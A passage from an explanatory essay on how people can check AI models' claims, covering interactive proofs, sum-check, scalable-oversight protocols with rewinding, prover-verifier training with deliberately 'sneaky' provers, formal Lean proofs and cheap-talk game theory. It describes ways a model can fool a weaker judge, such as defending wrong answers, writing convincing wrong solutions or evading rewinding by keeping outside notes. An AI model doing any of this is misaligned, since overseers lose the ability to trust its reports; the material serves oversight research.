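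To test the claim, the engineer tosses a coin to choose one of the diagrams, shuffles its server names at random, and asks the model which diagram the shuffled copy came from. If the networks differ, a powerful enough model can always identify the right diagram. If they are the same, the copy is equally likely to have come from either diagram, so the model can only guess, and its chance of guessing right twenty times in a row is about one in a million. Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson devised this protocol in the 1980s for one of the first problems found to have an interactive proof but no known short certificate.

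Goldwasser and colleagues had used the same idea for square numbers. If a number shares no factor with 15, its square leaves a remainder of 1 or 4 when divided by 15, so 7 does not count as a square. To test the claim that 7 is not a square, the verifier secretly picks a random number z that shares no factor with 15 and sends the remainder of either z² or 7z². With z = 2, she sends 4 or 13, and the prover can tell which she chose because only 4 is a square. If the prover falsely claimed that 4 is not a square, both possible messages would be squares and the prover would have to guess. When the divisor has hundreds of digits, the verifier has no practical way to identify the squares herself.

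The coins are essential because if the model could predict every question, it could write out the whole conversation in advance. The engineer could then check that text without asking anything, so predictable questions would add nothing to what the engineer could certify from a fixed explanation.

She knows the right reply to each question about the diagrams before she asks it, so she could have written the entire transcript herself. The replies persuade her because the model gave them without seeing her coin flips. A colleague who reads the transcript later learns nothing from it unless he trusts that she kept the flips secret.

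In some protocols the coins can be public, as long as the model must commit to each message before the next toss. László Babai proposed this version independently, and Goldwasser and Michael Sipser proved that it can certify the same problems as the version with private coins.

### Catching a lie with the sum-check protocol

The sum-check protocol uses public random choices to verify a large sum. A version with two variables is small enough to work by hand. Take the polynomial

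g(x, y) = x² + 3xy + 2y

and add up its values when x and y are each 0 or 1. The four values are 0, 2, 1 and 6, so the total is 9. Suppose the model claims that it is 10.

The judge asks the model for the sum over y as a polynomial in x. She checks that its values at x = 0 and x = 1 add up to the claimed total, then draws a random x between 0 and 100 and asks about that value. All results are remainders after division by 101. The table shows how one lie goes through the protocol.

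| Stage | Truth | What the lying model sends or implies | The judge's check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 9 | 10 | none yet |
| Sum over y, as a polynomial in x | 2x² + 3x + 2 | 2x² + 4x + 2 | 2 + 8 = 10, passes |
| Value at her random x = 5 | 67 | 72 | becomes the new total |
| g(5, y), as a polynomial in y | 17y + 25 | 22y + 25 | 25 + 47 = 72, passes |
| Value at her random y = 7 | 43 | 78 | she computes g(5, 7) = 43 herself, fails |

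The model had to send a false polynomial at the second stage. If it had sent the true one, the judge would have caught it, because 2 + 7 is 9, which doesn't match the total the model was defending. Two different polynomials of degree 2 or less agree at no more than two points, so a random x almost always leaves the model with another false total to defend. At the end the judge needs only one value of g, which she can compute. If she also checks that the polynomials have the right degrees, any lie about this total survives with probability at most 3/101, or about 3%.

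The protocol saves her no work with two variables. With thirty, the sum has more than a billion terms, but she only has to check thirty short polynomials and compute g once. An honest model still has to add up all the terms.

This lets a judge confirm that something never happens. Suppose thirty yes-or-no conditions determine whether the new payment code charges a customer twice, and a logical formula states which combinations cause it. With 1 for true and 0 for false, replacing "and" with multiplication and "not x" with 1 − x turns the formula into a polynomial. Its sum over all combinations counts the ones that cause a double charge, so the model is claiming that the sum is zero. If no condition appears in the formula more than ten times and the judge replaces 101 with a prime above 2³⁰, a false claim passes less than once in three million attempts.

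### What IP = PSPACE covers

*Lecture Notes 22*, from a course at Boston University, dates the main results to two weeks in December 1989. On the 13th, Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan had interactive proofs for counting problems like the one above, and on the 26th, Adi Shamir had a full description of what interactive proofs can do. Shamir (1992), in *IP = PSPACE*, states that a verifier using randomness and interaction can check in polynomial time exactly those proofs that someone can generate with polynomial space.

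A problem can be solved in polynomial space if the memory needed grows moderately with the size of the problem, though the time can be enormous. One example is deciding whether the first player wins a board game of limited length if both sides play perfectly. A laptop could verify the answer by questioning a powerful enough prover, even if working it out would take longer than the age of the universe. The theorem also implies that no single prover can convince a sound verifier of anything that takes more than polynomial space to settle.

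The theorem doesn't guarantee that an actual model can act as the prover, since that may require far more computing power than the model has. It also doesn't guarantee short proofs. ZKProof (2020) cites strong evidence that when a problem has a certificate, an interactive proof can't be much shorter than that certificate. Practical systems use cryptography to make proofs shorter, but these proofs are sound only against provers with limited computing power.

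Two further conditions matter more for the engineer. The problem must be stated formally, because the proof of IP = PSPACE converts every step of a computation into polynomials. The verifier must also be an algorithm that never makes a mistake.

### A human verifier who makes mistakes

*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) replaces that algorithm with a fallible person. In its main example, a language model draws up a conference schedule and claims it has no conflicts. The organizer writes a complete list of J requirements the schedule must meet. In each round she draws one at random, asks the model for the relevant entries and compares them with the original records. One requirement might be that Lee's two sessions do not overlap. If the records show Lee's keynote from 10:00 to 10:30 and Lee's panel from 10:15 to 10:45, the check fails whatever the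 model replies.

A schedule with a conflict breaks at least one requirement, so a correctly executed check lets it pass with probability at most q = 1 − 1/J. Suppose the organizer carries out each check correctly with probability at least c. The limit then rises to

q̄ = 1 − c(1 − q),

which assumes that every botched check lets the false claim through.

The organizer keeps an evidence value that starts at 1, and each passed check multiplies it by 1/q̄. She accepts the schedule when the value reaches 1/δ, where δ is the highest chance she will tolerate of accepting a false claim. She rejects the schedule if any check fails or if she runs out of rounds first.

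By the soundness theorem, a false claim reaches that threshold with probability at most δ, however the model adapts its answers. The proof treats the evidence value as the money of a gambler who starts with 1 and stakes everything on each check. A pass multiplies the money by 1/q̄. When the claim is false, a pass has probability at most q̄, so the money does not grow on average. If δ is 5%, the threshold is 20, and a false claim can reach it at most one time in twenty, since otherwise the average would exceed 1.

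The completeness theorem covers true claims. Call a reply adequate if it is truthful and passes when the organizer checks it correctly, and suppose the model gives an adequate reply in every round with probability at least a. If K passed checks are enough to reach the threshold, she accepts a true claim with probability at least (a × c)ᴷ. This is because every check passes if all the replies are adequate and all the checks are correct, and the chance of both in each round is at least a × c regardless of what happened before. If the two probabilities vary from round to round, the bound is the product of their values across the K rounds.

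Suppose there are 20 requirements, δ is 5% and the model's replies are always adequate.

| Checks carried out correctly | Passed checks needed to accept | Guaranteed chance of accepting a true claim |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 59 | 100% |
| 99.6% | 59 | 79% |
| 99% | 60 | 55% |
| 90% | 66 | 0.1% |

A 10% error rate adds only seven checks, but it removes the guarantee that a true claim will pass, because one mistake in 66 checks may be enough to reject a perfect schedule. This is the worst case, in which every mistake helps a false claim or hurts a true one. Real mistakes would sometimes do the opposite. But even if only half of her mistakes made a true claim fail, it would pass all 66 checks only about 3% of the time.

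The 5% limit applies to the chance that she accepts a schedule that has a conflict. The chance that an accepted schedule has a conflict also depends on how many of the model's schedules are sound. With perfect checking, if 80% of them are sound, at least 98.8% of those she accepts will be sound. If only 10% are, the figure could be as low as 69%.

### When small checks beat one large one

An organizer who never made mistakes would do better to check all 20 requirements once than to check 59 drawn at random. Zhang and colleagues make the same point about a schedule with 100 requirements, where random drawing takes 332 passed checks when each check is 90% accurate. A single conflict appears in only one of the possible questions, so most draws miss it.

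Sum-check doesn't have this problem. A false total leads to a contradiction at almost every value the judge might draw, because two different polynomials agree at few points. Freivalds' test of a matrix product, described earlier, exposes a wrong product with probability at least one half. If each check catches a false claim half the time, five perfect checks reduce the chance of missing it to about 3%.

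Zhang and colleagues use that test to compare one large check with several small ones. In their example, a reviewer has to decide whether a model has multiplied two 20-by-20 matrices correctly. She wants at most a 5% chance of accepting a wrong product and at most a 10% chance of rejecting a right one. She can multiply the matrices herself, which would settle the question if she made no mistakes, or divide the same effort among five random tests.

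| Method | Highest chance of accepting a wrong product | Lowest chance of accepting a right product |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply the matrices directly | 6.2% | 93.8% |
| Five random tests | 3.3% | 91.1% |

Only the five random tests meet both targets. A mistake in the direct multiplication can let a wrong product through, and no later check catches it. With the random tests, any product, right or wrong, has to pass all five to be accepted. This makes wrong products less likely to get through, but to avoid rejecting too many right ones, each of these smaller checks must be more reliable than the direct multiplication. With four tests, the risk of accepting a wrong product would be too high, and six tests would reject too many right ones.

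The reliability figures come from an assumed formula for how effort, expertise and difficulty affect people, not from measurements. If the direct multiplication were half as demanding as assumed, it would also meet both targets. Even so, splitting a review helps when the pieces are much easier to check and each has a good chance of exposing a false claim, while splitting a hard check into equally hard pieces makes the review worse.

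Real reviewers also want to follow up on anything that looks suspicious. The protocol allows this if each round has a chance, fixed in advance, of being a random draw from the full list. The theorem's guarantee relies only on that chance because nobody knows how often follow-up questions would find conflicts, though they may well find them sooner. With 20 requirements and a perfect organizer who draws at random in half of her rounds, the number of passed checks needed therefore rises from 59 to 119.

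### Simulations with a model as the verifier

Zhang and colleagues also report simulations in which one language model answered a question and defended its answer while a second model challenged it. The second model could accept the answer, reject it or ask again. The researchers measured how often it accepted the first answer without revision. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, and from Humanity's Last Exam, a harder collection written by experts, of which they used 513 multiple-choice questions.

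| Questions | Answering model and checking model | False first answers accepted unchanged | True first answers accepted unchanged | Accuracy of accepted answers minus the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | 15% | 67% | +42 points |
| GPQA Diamond | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini | 4% | 54% | +35 points |
| GPQA Diamond | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 3 of 8 | 57% | +7 points |
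| Humanity's Last Exam | Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | 32% | 25% | −7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37% | 73% | +28 points |

On GPQA, a judge who began at 50% should have raised her estimate to about 82% when Haiku accepted Sonnet's answer. On Humanity's Last Exam, she should have lowered it to about 44% after the same result from the same models, although the difference could be due to chance. Haiku may not have known enough to see which answers needed a challenge.

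In a separate test, Sonnet was told to defend a wrong answer to every GPQA question. Haiku accepted 6% of those answers, or 9% when Sonnet was also told that its checker was a smaller model and that it should be convincing. Both rates are lower than the 15% for Sonnet's honest mistakes, probably because honest mistakes are concentrated on the hardest questions, while the deliberate ones covered easy questions too.

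The simulations show how a capable model behaves when it questions another without the theorems' safeguards. They don't test the theorems themselves, because the checking model chose its own questions, with no list to draw from and no threshold to reach. Acceptance was good evidence for some pairs and no evidence for another, and a judge who saw only the word "accepted" couldn't have told which.

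### What the guarantees require of a judge

The theorems apply to fixed claims that are definitely true or false, such as "no two of Lee's sessions overlap". "This change is safe to release" is not such a claim. The engineer can replace it with a formal statement about thirty conditions, but then the proof covers only those. Similarly, a schedule can agree with every record and still fail because a record was out of date. Zhang and colleagues' framework excludes preferences, contested judgements and claims about how a program behaves on every input.

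The judge also needs to know how likely each question is to expose a false claim. If the new code charges a customer twice in one in a million possible orderings of events, it would have to pass about three million random tests to meet the 5% limit. A model that answers twenty follow-up questions well may deserve some trust, but the judge can't calculate how much without knowing that probability.

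Her own errors are harder to bound. The theorems require c to hold after every possible conversation, not just on average. Suppose the organizer is right 99% of the time overall but always misreads sessions listed in another time zone. If the only conflict involves such a session, she will miss it every time she draws it, and more rounds won't help. A model could also give truthful replies in a form that makes mistakes more likely. Nobody has yet measured how reliably people carry out checks like these.

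The limit also applies only to a single review. If a model can submit another schedule each time one is rejected, and every schedule it submits has a conflict, the chance that at least one is accepted may exceed 50% after fourteen attempts, and models in training make far more attempts than that.

### Bringing human judgements into the proof

Many questions people ask AI models depend on judgements that nobody can write as a formula. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, treat such a judgement as an oracle, a black box that answers questions but can't be inspected. A task then becomes a computation that consults the oracle at certain points. The proof of IP = PSPACE breaks down here because it requires turning every step into polynomials, which can't be done for a step whose workings are hidden.

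No single-prover protocol can handle every computation of this kind, because when a single wrong judgement anywhere can change the result, the verifier has to check every judgement. Protocols with two competing provers avoid this, but they need one of the provers to be truthful. Chen and colleagues keep the single prover but require the computation to be robust, meaning that its result stays the same even if a small share ε of the judgements change.

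*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) makes this approach much more efficient by using the ability of whoever runs an AI model to save and restore its state. The verifier is a program, and people only supply judgements. The model records its computation, including the answer it claims a person would give at every point. It encodes this record so that changing any entry changes a large part of the encoded text, much as polynomials spread the effect of a false claim in the sum-check protocol. The program then checks, without human judgement, that those answers lead to the claimed result. It also picks a few of the answers at random and puts the same questions to a real person.

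Robustness makes a few questions enough, because the result can be false only if more than a share ε of the answers are wrong. Suppose a task involves 10,000 judgements and ε is 10%. If the other steps are almost free of error, asking a person 29 randomly chosen questions limits the chance of accepting a false result to 5%.

The encoded record is very long, so the program reads only a few symbols of it. A dishonest model might make up each symbol when asked, to fit the earlier questions. To prevent this, before each question the program resets the model to the state it was in when it fixed the record, so its answer can't depend on what else the program has asked. Other proof systems hold the prover to its record with cryptography, which relies on certain problems being hard. Guan and colleagues question whether scalable oversight should depend on such assumptions, citing recent AI-discovered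 results, still under review, that would refute the exponential time hypothesis if correct. That hypothesis is a long-standing conjecture about how much time certain logic problems take.

Guan and colleagues tested the protocol with a small image classifier in place of the person. The classifier was given six pixels of a handwritten digit and was right 59% of the time. The task was to find whether a majority of up to 67 million such six-pixel samples favoured a particular digit. At the largest size, the verifier needed about 80 of the classifier's answers and took an eighth of the time of a direct count, while the prover took about sixty times as long as the count. The test shows that the amount of computation is manageable, but not that the protocol was needed. As they acknowledge, the verifier could have estimated the majority without a prover by drawing about as many samples itself.

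The guarantee fails if the model can keep notes anywhere that restoring it doesn't erase. That would be a concern for a model that can write files or use the internet. The engineer would also have to control the machine, or trust the company that runs the model to restore it faithfully.

The protocol also models human judgement as an oracle that always gives the same answer to the same question and is correct by definition. A successful proof therefore shows what follows from a person's judgements, even if those judgements are mistaken.

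Robustness may be the hardest condition to meet. Chen and colleagues argue that it is natural to require it, because human judgement is unreliable and a result that depends on a few answers means little. They suggest asking several people and taking the majority answer, which works for accidental errors but not always for deliberate ones. In one of their examples, every passage of a long contract must be correct. Suppose the contract has 1,000 passages and five people judge each one. To hide a single bad passage, the model has to misreport only three of the 5,000 judgements, and a random sample would almost certainly miss them. The engineer's claim has the same weakness, since a single sequence of events that charges a customer twice makes it false.

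## Models trained to be checkable and proofs checked by machine

The protocols in the previous section rely on the judge's procedure to catch false claims, whatever model she faces. Researchers can also train the model to write solutions that a weaker judge finds easy to check. But training a model for its judge's approval can make wrong answers look clearer along with right ones. The engineer's explanations were worth 0.34 per change when 90% of right changes and 30% of wrong ones looked clear, but would be worth nothing if 90% of both looked clear. Prover–verifier training tries to keep wrong solutions from looking as clear as right ones by producing wrong solutions on purpose and training the judge on them.

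### Training a prover against a small verifier

*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (2021) introduced prover-verifier games for yes-or-no questions. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI applied them to school mathematics problems in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), using models of the GPT-4 family. They took problems with known answers and trained a large prover on half of them and a much smaller verifier on the other half.

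In each round of training, the researchers first collect equal numbers of right and wrong solutions from the starting prover and the provers of earlier rounds, and train the verifier to score the right ones higher. Then they train the prover, telling it at random to be either "helpful" or "sneaky". In the helpful role, it gets the highest reward for right solutions that the verifier scores highly. In the sneaky role, it gets the highest reward for wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly. The next round's verifier also trains on these new solutions, so it has to learn to detect the errors that the previous verifier missed.

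The reward compares each solution's score with the average for the same problem. A solution that scores 0.8 above average gets a reward of 0.8 if its correctness matches the role and −0.8 if it doesn't, while any solution at or below average gets −1. In the helpful role, a convincing wrong solution can therefore get a higher reward than an unconvincing right one. Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that put correctness first, but the verifier did not steadily become harder to fool. They suspect that the two roles drifted into different styles and that the verifier learned to recognise the styles instead of the errors.

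With the first reward, the prover needed more and more training in later rounds to find wrong solutions that fooled the verifier. The method worked when the verifier's initial training had used between about a thousandth and a sixtieth as much computing power as the prover's. When it had used only a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and the provers were weak. A verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust, and the provers trained with it were accurate but hard to follow. Kirchner and colleagues did not tune every setting, so these limits are rough, but they suggest that a judge can be too weak for this method to help.

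They then tested whether solutions that were easy for a small model to check were also easy for people. Raters had 45 seconds to decide whether a solution was valid. When the researchers trained a prover only to get correct answers, its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible, and raters became slower and less accurate. With prover–verifier training, raters became faster and more accurate on helpful solutions from round to round. By the end, they did as well on these solutions as on those from the starting model, which solved fewer problems.

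Raters also became worse at judging sneaky solutions over the rounds, although that result comes from a pilot study with design flaws. Unlike the verifier, the raters had not trained on such solutions. The training therefore makes explanations clearer when a model is trying to help, but it doesn't better protect people from a model that isn't.

The method also made the prover less accurate. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts the accuracy of Kirchner and colleagues' prover at about 60%, compared with 80% for a prover trained only to be correct. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss the legibility tax and suggest that a second model might avoid it by turning the first model's working into a readable proof.

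Kim and Lee built such a system by training one model to solve problems and a second, the translator, to rewrite its solutions so that a small verifier could check them. The translator had to keep the solver's answer. A sneaky version argued for wrong answers, as in the original game.

| Model | Accuracy on school mathematics problems |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 9.6% |
| Solver trained only for right answers | 57.0% |
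| Solver followed by translator | 56.9% |
| Single prover in the ordinary game | 22.3% |

The translator lost almost none of the solver's accuracy. Kim and Lee point out that the single prover could not reason before writing its proof, which may account for some of its low score. They also ran no tests with people, so the only evidence that the translations are easier to follow is the verifier's scores and the researchers' own reading of samples.

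A translator that kept every answer and made all of them more convincing would do harm here, because the solver was wrong on 43% of the problems. Kim and Lee therefore penalised translations of wrong answers that the verifier found more convincing than average. Using a translator also avoids training the solver's own reasoning to please a reader, which was the mistake in Google's accidental run. But the judge then reads a text that the translator wrote for her, which may contain little information about how the solver reached its answer.

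### A guarantee for each claim or a good average

A verifier can perform well on average and still miss every error of one kind. Suppose 20% of the model's code changes are wrong, and the errors fall into twenty equally common kinds. A trained verifier accepts every correct change and catches all errors of nineteen kinds, but misses all errors of the twentieth. It therefore misses only 5% of wrong changes, and an engineer who follows its verdicts gets an average payoff of 0.77 per change. If further training moves all of the model's errors into the kind the verifier misses, her payoff falls to 0.20, the same as with no verifier. A verifier with at most a 5% chance of missing each wrong change, whatever its kind, would still guarantee her an average of 0.77.

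Noga Amit, Shafi Goldwasser and others get that stronger guarantee by fixing the verifier in advance and training only the prover, which they call a Self-Proving Model. In Zhang and colleagues' summary, the verifier must be sound against every possible prover, while the model's success in convincing it is averaged over a set of questions.

The greatest common divisor of two numbers shows how this can work. Suppose the engineer asks for the greatest common divisor of 8,051 and 8,633, and the model answers 97 and adds that

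14 × 8,633 − 15 × 8,051 = 97.

She checks the equation and confirms that 97 divides both numbers. Any number that divides both must also divide the left side of the equation, so it divides 97 and can't be larger than 97. A wrong answer can't pass this check, however the model was trained. Training affects only how often the model finds multipliers that work. If it finds them for 90% of questions, she has no certificate for the other 10%.

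This requires someone to write down a sound check, which nobody can do for most questions. In *Neural Interactive Proofs*, Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) study verifiers that learn from labelled examples how to question a prover. Some of their methods add a second prover, which in principle lets the verifier settle more questions than it could with one. They tested their methods on a small version of the problem of telling networks apart and on checking whether code meets its specification.

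Hammond and Adam-Day's theory also explains why the training objective matters. Machine learning usually minimises the average error, and a verifier trained that way may be easy to fool with particular pieces of code. They would prefer to minimise the worst-case error. But researchers can measure only the worst case among the examples they have, and a model may later find a worse one.

Kirchner and colleagues prove that their game leads to perfect completeness and soundness when played to a stable outcome in which the verifier commits to its strategy first. The theorem assumes that the prover can be any fixed rule from problems to solutions. The researchers acknowledge that language models don't meet this condition and that training may not find the stable outcome. Hammond and Adam-Day show that when players of the original single-message game have a wider choice of strategies, a stable outcome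 may not be a valid proof system, and vice versa.

### Proofs in a formal language

In mathematics, proof assistants such as Lean are a practical way to get a guarantee for each claim. People or AI systems write definitions, statements and proofs in a programming language, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows. The judge doesn't need to read the proof or know how a model found it. A proof can also cover every possible case at once. For example, it could show that no sequence of events makes the payment code charge a customer twice, which is hard to check with random questions.

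The kernel can also have faults. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean for mathematicians, mentions a soundness bug in Lean, the kind of error that can let a checker accept a false proof. Running the check takes relatively little human effort, but it can take a lot of computing power. When Anthropic asked the blog's author to look at its 13 million lines of Lean code for Fermat's Last Theorem, the author's machine ran out of memory, and the code compiled only on a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

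The largest case so far is the classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of all finite systems of symmetries. The original proof runs to roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (Axiom Math, 2026) describes how the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days to produce a complete version in Lean, about 43.1 million lines long.

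The work exposed errors in the published arguments. Most were small, such as misprints or missing conditions, but Axiom called 34 departures from the published record noteworthy. The most substantial concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, one of the main steps. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, report finding a problem in a published argument for the theorem and proving it by another route. Cook (2026), in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem*, says that the theorem was true although its proof was wrong. A judge who had relied on the published proof would have accepted a true statement for a bad reason, and could not have discovered this from the statement alone.

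### What the formal statement leaves to people

The kernel confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement, but someone still has to decide whether that statement means what people intended. Xena gives the example of an attempt to state Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when n is at least 3 and a, b and c are natural numbers. Lean counts zero as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. It still compiles, because Lean accepts a false statement as long as nobody offers a proof of it.

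A mistake like this shows up when no one can find a proof. Mistakes that make a statement too weak are harder to notice, because the proof still succeeds. If the engineer asks for a proof that the new code never charges a customer twice, code that never charges anyone would meet her request.

The same concern applies to Axiom's theorem. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, including those of all 26 exceptional groups that belong to no infinite family. The Xena post reported that, as of November 2026, its writer had not met anyone who claimed to have checked those definitions carefully. It considered Axiom's proof the best evidence that the statement was right. The proof is good evidence against some mistakes. If a definition described the wrong group, the right one would be missing from the list and the theorem would probably be false. But if a definition were loose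 enough to fit extra groups, the theorem would be true but weaker than intended, and the proof would not reveal the mistake.

Of the 290 theorems in OpenAI's October release that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. For example, one paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its main Lean theorem is a corollary from the paper. According to Xena, OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but anyone who read only that the paper came with Lean code could easily be misled.

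OpenAI's proof about quantum Yang–Mills theory shows how much expertise this kind of checking can take. The theory describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, and the Lean proof establishes that a pure version of it exists as a well-defined mathematical object in four dimensions. Five outside experts reviewed the proof and report in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) that a computer settles whether the formal proof is valid, but that the hard question is whether the theorem proved is the one announced.

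The formal theorem that OpenAI first offered as a test was slightly too weak to show that the object constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the submission passed them. The committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work behind the construction, which a proof checker does not check. Its members had begun by comparing the definitions and statements with the standard ones in physics and mathematics, as Douglas and colleagues explained in an earlier statement. According to *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète* (Lausson, 2026), the committee planned to release the Lean version first and another 1,147 pages later.

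With the formal proof, the committee did not have to confirm every step. The remaining work was much smaller but still required experts in the field. A judge who could neither follow the proof nor assess the statement would have had to trust those experts.

### Certified results that nobody understands

A mathematician can know that a theorem is true without knowing why. On 11 September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published a declaration on this difference. Tao (2026) posted it in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, with an account of how it came about. The medallists accept that AI can now solve major open problems in many fields, but they regard solving problems as a tool for reaching understanding and a rough measure of it. They warn that deciding ever faster whether statements are true or false could damage the conditions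 in which new ideas develop. Mathematicians normally spend years explaining and simplifying a result before students can learn it.

Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, disagrees in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). Nguyen accepts that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but argues that what counts as understanding has always changed. The human proof of the classification was already too long for any individual to absorb fully, and groups of mathematicians can work to interpret what AI produces as they have interpreted one another's work. The comparison is fair up to a point, but each article in the 15,000-page human proof had an author who presumably understood it when writing it, while a proof by AI agents may have parts that no person has ever understood.

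If a judge only has to accept or reject one theorem, and she has checked the statement and has a proof she can trust, understanding the proof adds nothing. Understanding becomes valuable when she has other decisions to make. Suppose the engineer accepts the new payment code because Lean has checked a proof that it never charges twice, provided that the payment company sends each request at most three times. A year later the company raises the limit to five. The proof no longer covers her case, and she can't tell from the certificate alone whether the code is still safe. If she understands why the proof works, she may see at once that the limit never mattered, or that it was essential. Otherwise she needs a new proof, and she won't know to ask for one unless she notices that the limit has changed.

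## Explanations the judge cannot check: cheap talk

A formal proof lets the engineer accept a claim without trusting the model that proved it, but most explanations don't come with one. The model may write that it considered what happens when two requests arrive together and found no problem, and she may be unable to confirm this in twenty minutes. Game theorists use the term cheap talk for messages that the sender can send without any direct loss and that the receiver can't check. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with verifiable disclosure, in which a sender can withhold information but can't lie.

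What a judge can learn from cheap talk depends on the sender's interests. When the sender is an AI model, we can take its interests to be whatever its training rewarded.

### A model rewarded for acceptance

Suppose developers reward the model whenever the engineer accepts a change, whether or not the change is right. In the original example, 90% of right changes and 30% of wrong ones had clear explanations, which were worth 0.34 per change. The model earns nothing from a wrong change that she rejects, so training favours whatever makes the explanations of wrong changes look clearer. If a share w of wrong changes look clear, the explanation is worth

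0.52 − 0.6w

to her until w reaches the 87% mentioned earlier, and nothing after that. That is slightly before the 90% at which right and wrong changes would look the same. Between those two figures, an unclear explanation is still a sign of a fault, but too weak a sign to change her decision. The model now gets every change accepted, up from 78% at the start.

The same incentive can hurt the model too. Suppose only 60% of its changes are right. Without explanations she would reject all of them, because accepting them would lose her 0.6 on average. If 90% of the right changes and 30% of the wrong ones looked clear, as before, she would accept the 66% that looked clear and gain 0.18 on average, so both sides would be better off. But the model can't commit to those rates. Once it has written a wrong change, a clear explanation always serves it better than an unclear one. When more than 45%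 of wrong changes look clear, fewer than 75% of the clear ones are right, and she goes back to rejecting everything.

### Why cheap talk can't improve a yes-or-no decision

The result holds for messages of any kind and any number of follow-up questions, so it does not depend on sorting explanations into clear and unclear ones. It concerns equilibrium, where neither side could do better by changing only its own strategy. The assumptions are that the model's reward depends only on whether the engineer accepts, and that she has no information of her own about whether the answer is right.

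Let q be the chance that she accepts when the answer is right. A model with a wrong answer can write exactly what it would have written if the answer were right, and can do the same with every reply. It therefore gets a wrong answer accepted with probability at least q. By the same argument in reverse, the probability can't be higher than q either. With 80% of changes right, her expected payoff is

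0.8 × q × 1 − 0.2 × q × 3 = 0.2q.

This is at most 0.2, which she could get by accepting everything without reading it. With other numbers, her payoff is still a weighted average of what she would get by always accepting and by always rejecting, so it can't exceed the better of the two. The messages may carry some information, but none that improves her decision.

In some equilibria, called babbling equilibria, the messages are unrelated to what the sender knows and the receiver ignores them. *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (2025) proves that babbling is the only possible outcome in a model of two sides that may be hostile. Well-meaning and hostile senders both want the other side to cooperate more, so the receiver can't use free messages to tell them apart. Messages can convey some information if sending them makes the sender worse off, even by an arbitrarily small amount, and the loss is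 greater for one kind of sender than for the other.

The assumption about the judge's own information also matters. In the shipping example, the engineer knew which unit the warehouse used and the model didn't. If the model considers both units equally likely, it can't predict whether she will accept a total based on kilograms or one based on pounds, so it gains nothing by lying about which unit it assumed. The explanation can still be worth the full 0.5 to her. But if the model knew that 60% of warehouses used kilograms, it could get a trusting judge to accept more totals by always saying "kilograms".

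### When the judge has more than two choices

A model that only wants acceptance can still give useful advice about which of several options to accept. Suppose it offers two versions of the code. In 80% of cases exactly one version is right, and in the rest both are wrong. An engineer who picked at random would be right 40% of the time, so without advice she rejects both. The model earns the same reward whichever version she accepts, so it has no reason to recommend the wrong one. If it recommends the right version whenever there is one, she accepts its recommendation and averages 0.2, although she still can't tell when both versions are wrong.

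*Persuasion by Cheap Talk* (Chakraborty and Harbaugh) shows that an expert can always make credible comparisons of this kind when a question has several dimensions, even if the expert's preferences do not depend on the truth. *Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives* (Lipnowski and Ravid, 2020) finds that such an expert gains credibility by making self-serving information less precise.

But these results are fragile. *Robust equilibria in cheap-talk games with fairly transparent motives* (2023) cites a proof that no informative equilibrium in Chakraborty and Harbaugh's setting survives slight uncertainty about what the sender prefers. *Robust Communication Between Parties with Nearly Independent Preferences* (2024) finds that persuasion is almost always impossible once the sender's preferences are partly private. In the example, a model with even a slight preference for one version would recommend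 it whether or not it was right.

### Partly shared interests

Often a model's interests partly match the judge's. Suppose the engineer must decide what share of her team's time to spend on payment faults. The right share, ω, is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and it is available to the model but not to her. If she chooses a, her payoff is −(a − ω)² and the model's is −(a − ω − b)², where b is the model's bias. With b = 0.12, the model's payoff is highest when she spends 12 percentage points more than she should.

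If the judge believed every figure the model gave, the model would add 0.12 to the truth. If she subtracted 0.12 to correct for this, the model would add 0.24, and so on. Exact reporting therefore can't be an equilibrium. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) proves that in every equilibrium the sender, here the model, in effect reports only which of several intervals contains the truth. Each interval has to be wide enough that the model gains nothing by claiming the next one up.

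Take two intervals that meet at t. When the judge hears "low", her best choice is the middle of the lower interval, t/2. When she hears "high", it is (t + 1)/2. If the truth is exactly t, the model must be indifferent between the two messages. If it preferred "high", it would also say "high" when the truth was slightly below t, and t would not be the boundary. Indifference means that the model's ideal choice, t + b, lies halfway between her two choices:

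t + b = (2t + 1)/4, so t = 1/2 − 2b.

For b = 0.12, the boundary is at 0.26 and her choices are 0.13 and 0.63. At the boundary, the model's ideal choice is 0.38, which is 0.25 from both.

With more intervals, the same condition makes each one longer than the one below it by 4b. N intervals fit between 0 and 1 only if the lowest has a positive length, which requires

2bN(N − 1) < 1.

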